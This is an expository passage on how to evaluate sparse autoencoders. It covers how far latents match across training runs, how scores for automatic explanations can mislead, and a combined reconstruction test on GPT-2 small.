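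Two SAEs can recover human concepts about equally well and still share few latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, the SAE trained on 5 million tokens did about as well on one-latent probing as the large-data SAE, but only 2.2% of its latents also appeared in the large-data SAE by Paulo and Belrose's criterion. With 50 million tokens, the share was 29%. In two of the paper's three example pairs from another design, the matching latents have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs began from the same random weights. Runs with different starting weights might agree even less.

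The latent that passes the test for French in one SAE can therefore be rather different from the one that passes it in another. Researchers who want to study a particular latent should train several SAEs, find the latent that best matches the concept in each, and check whether these latents are similar.

### Scores for automatic explanations

Explanation scores, which measure how well an automatic description predicts where a latent fires, don't require a list either, so latents that nobody expected can score well. Paulo and Belrose found a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its closest match in a second SAE had almost nothing in common with it.

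SAEs with a high average score can still reconstruct the model's activations less well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* also tests choosing training data to favour activations unlike those already chosen. In 79% of comparisons, SAEs trained on this data had better explanation scores than SAEs trained on a random sample of the same size, but they tended to reconstruct activations less well.

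The form of the explanation also affects the score. Gao and colleagues used a method that needs little compute and describes a latent by short patterns of tokens. It takes a text on which the latent fires, finds the shortest stretch ending at the firing token that still makes the latent fire, and tests which tokens in that stretch can be replaced without stopping it. This method would explain a latent for the word "inflation" almost perfectly, but it would do worse on a latent for the concept, because writers can say in many ways that life has become more expensive, and patterns from a few texts would miss most of them. The latent for the word would therefore score higher, even though it matches the concept less well. Latents that fire on nearly every token are also easy to explain, so an SAE with 2,048 latents, 512 of them active at a time, scored well on average.

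Gao and colleagues also tried a combined test that covers some of these gaps. They used each latent's explanation to predict its value, rebuilt the activation from the predicted values, and measured how much worse GPT-2 small became at predicting text. Missing latents and poor explanations both harm the result, so an SAE can't score well with only a few clear latents. Larger and sparser SAEs did better, and the explanations accounted for more of the model's behaviour than pairs of adjacent words could. But a good overall result would not show that any latent tracks inflation, because a model could lose that concept and still predict most text almost as well.
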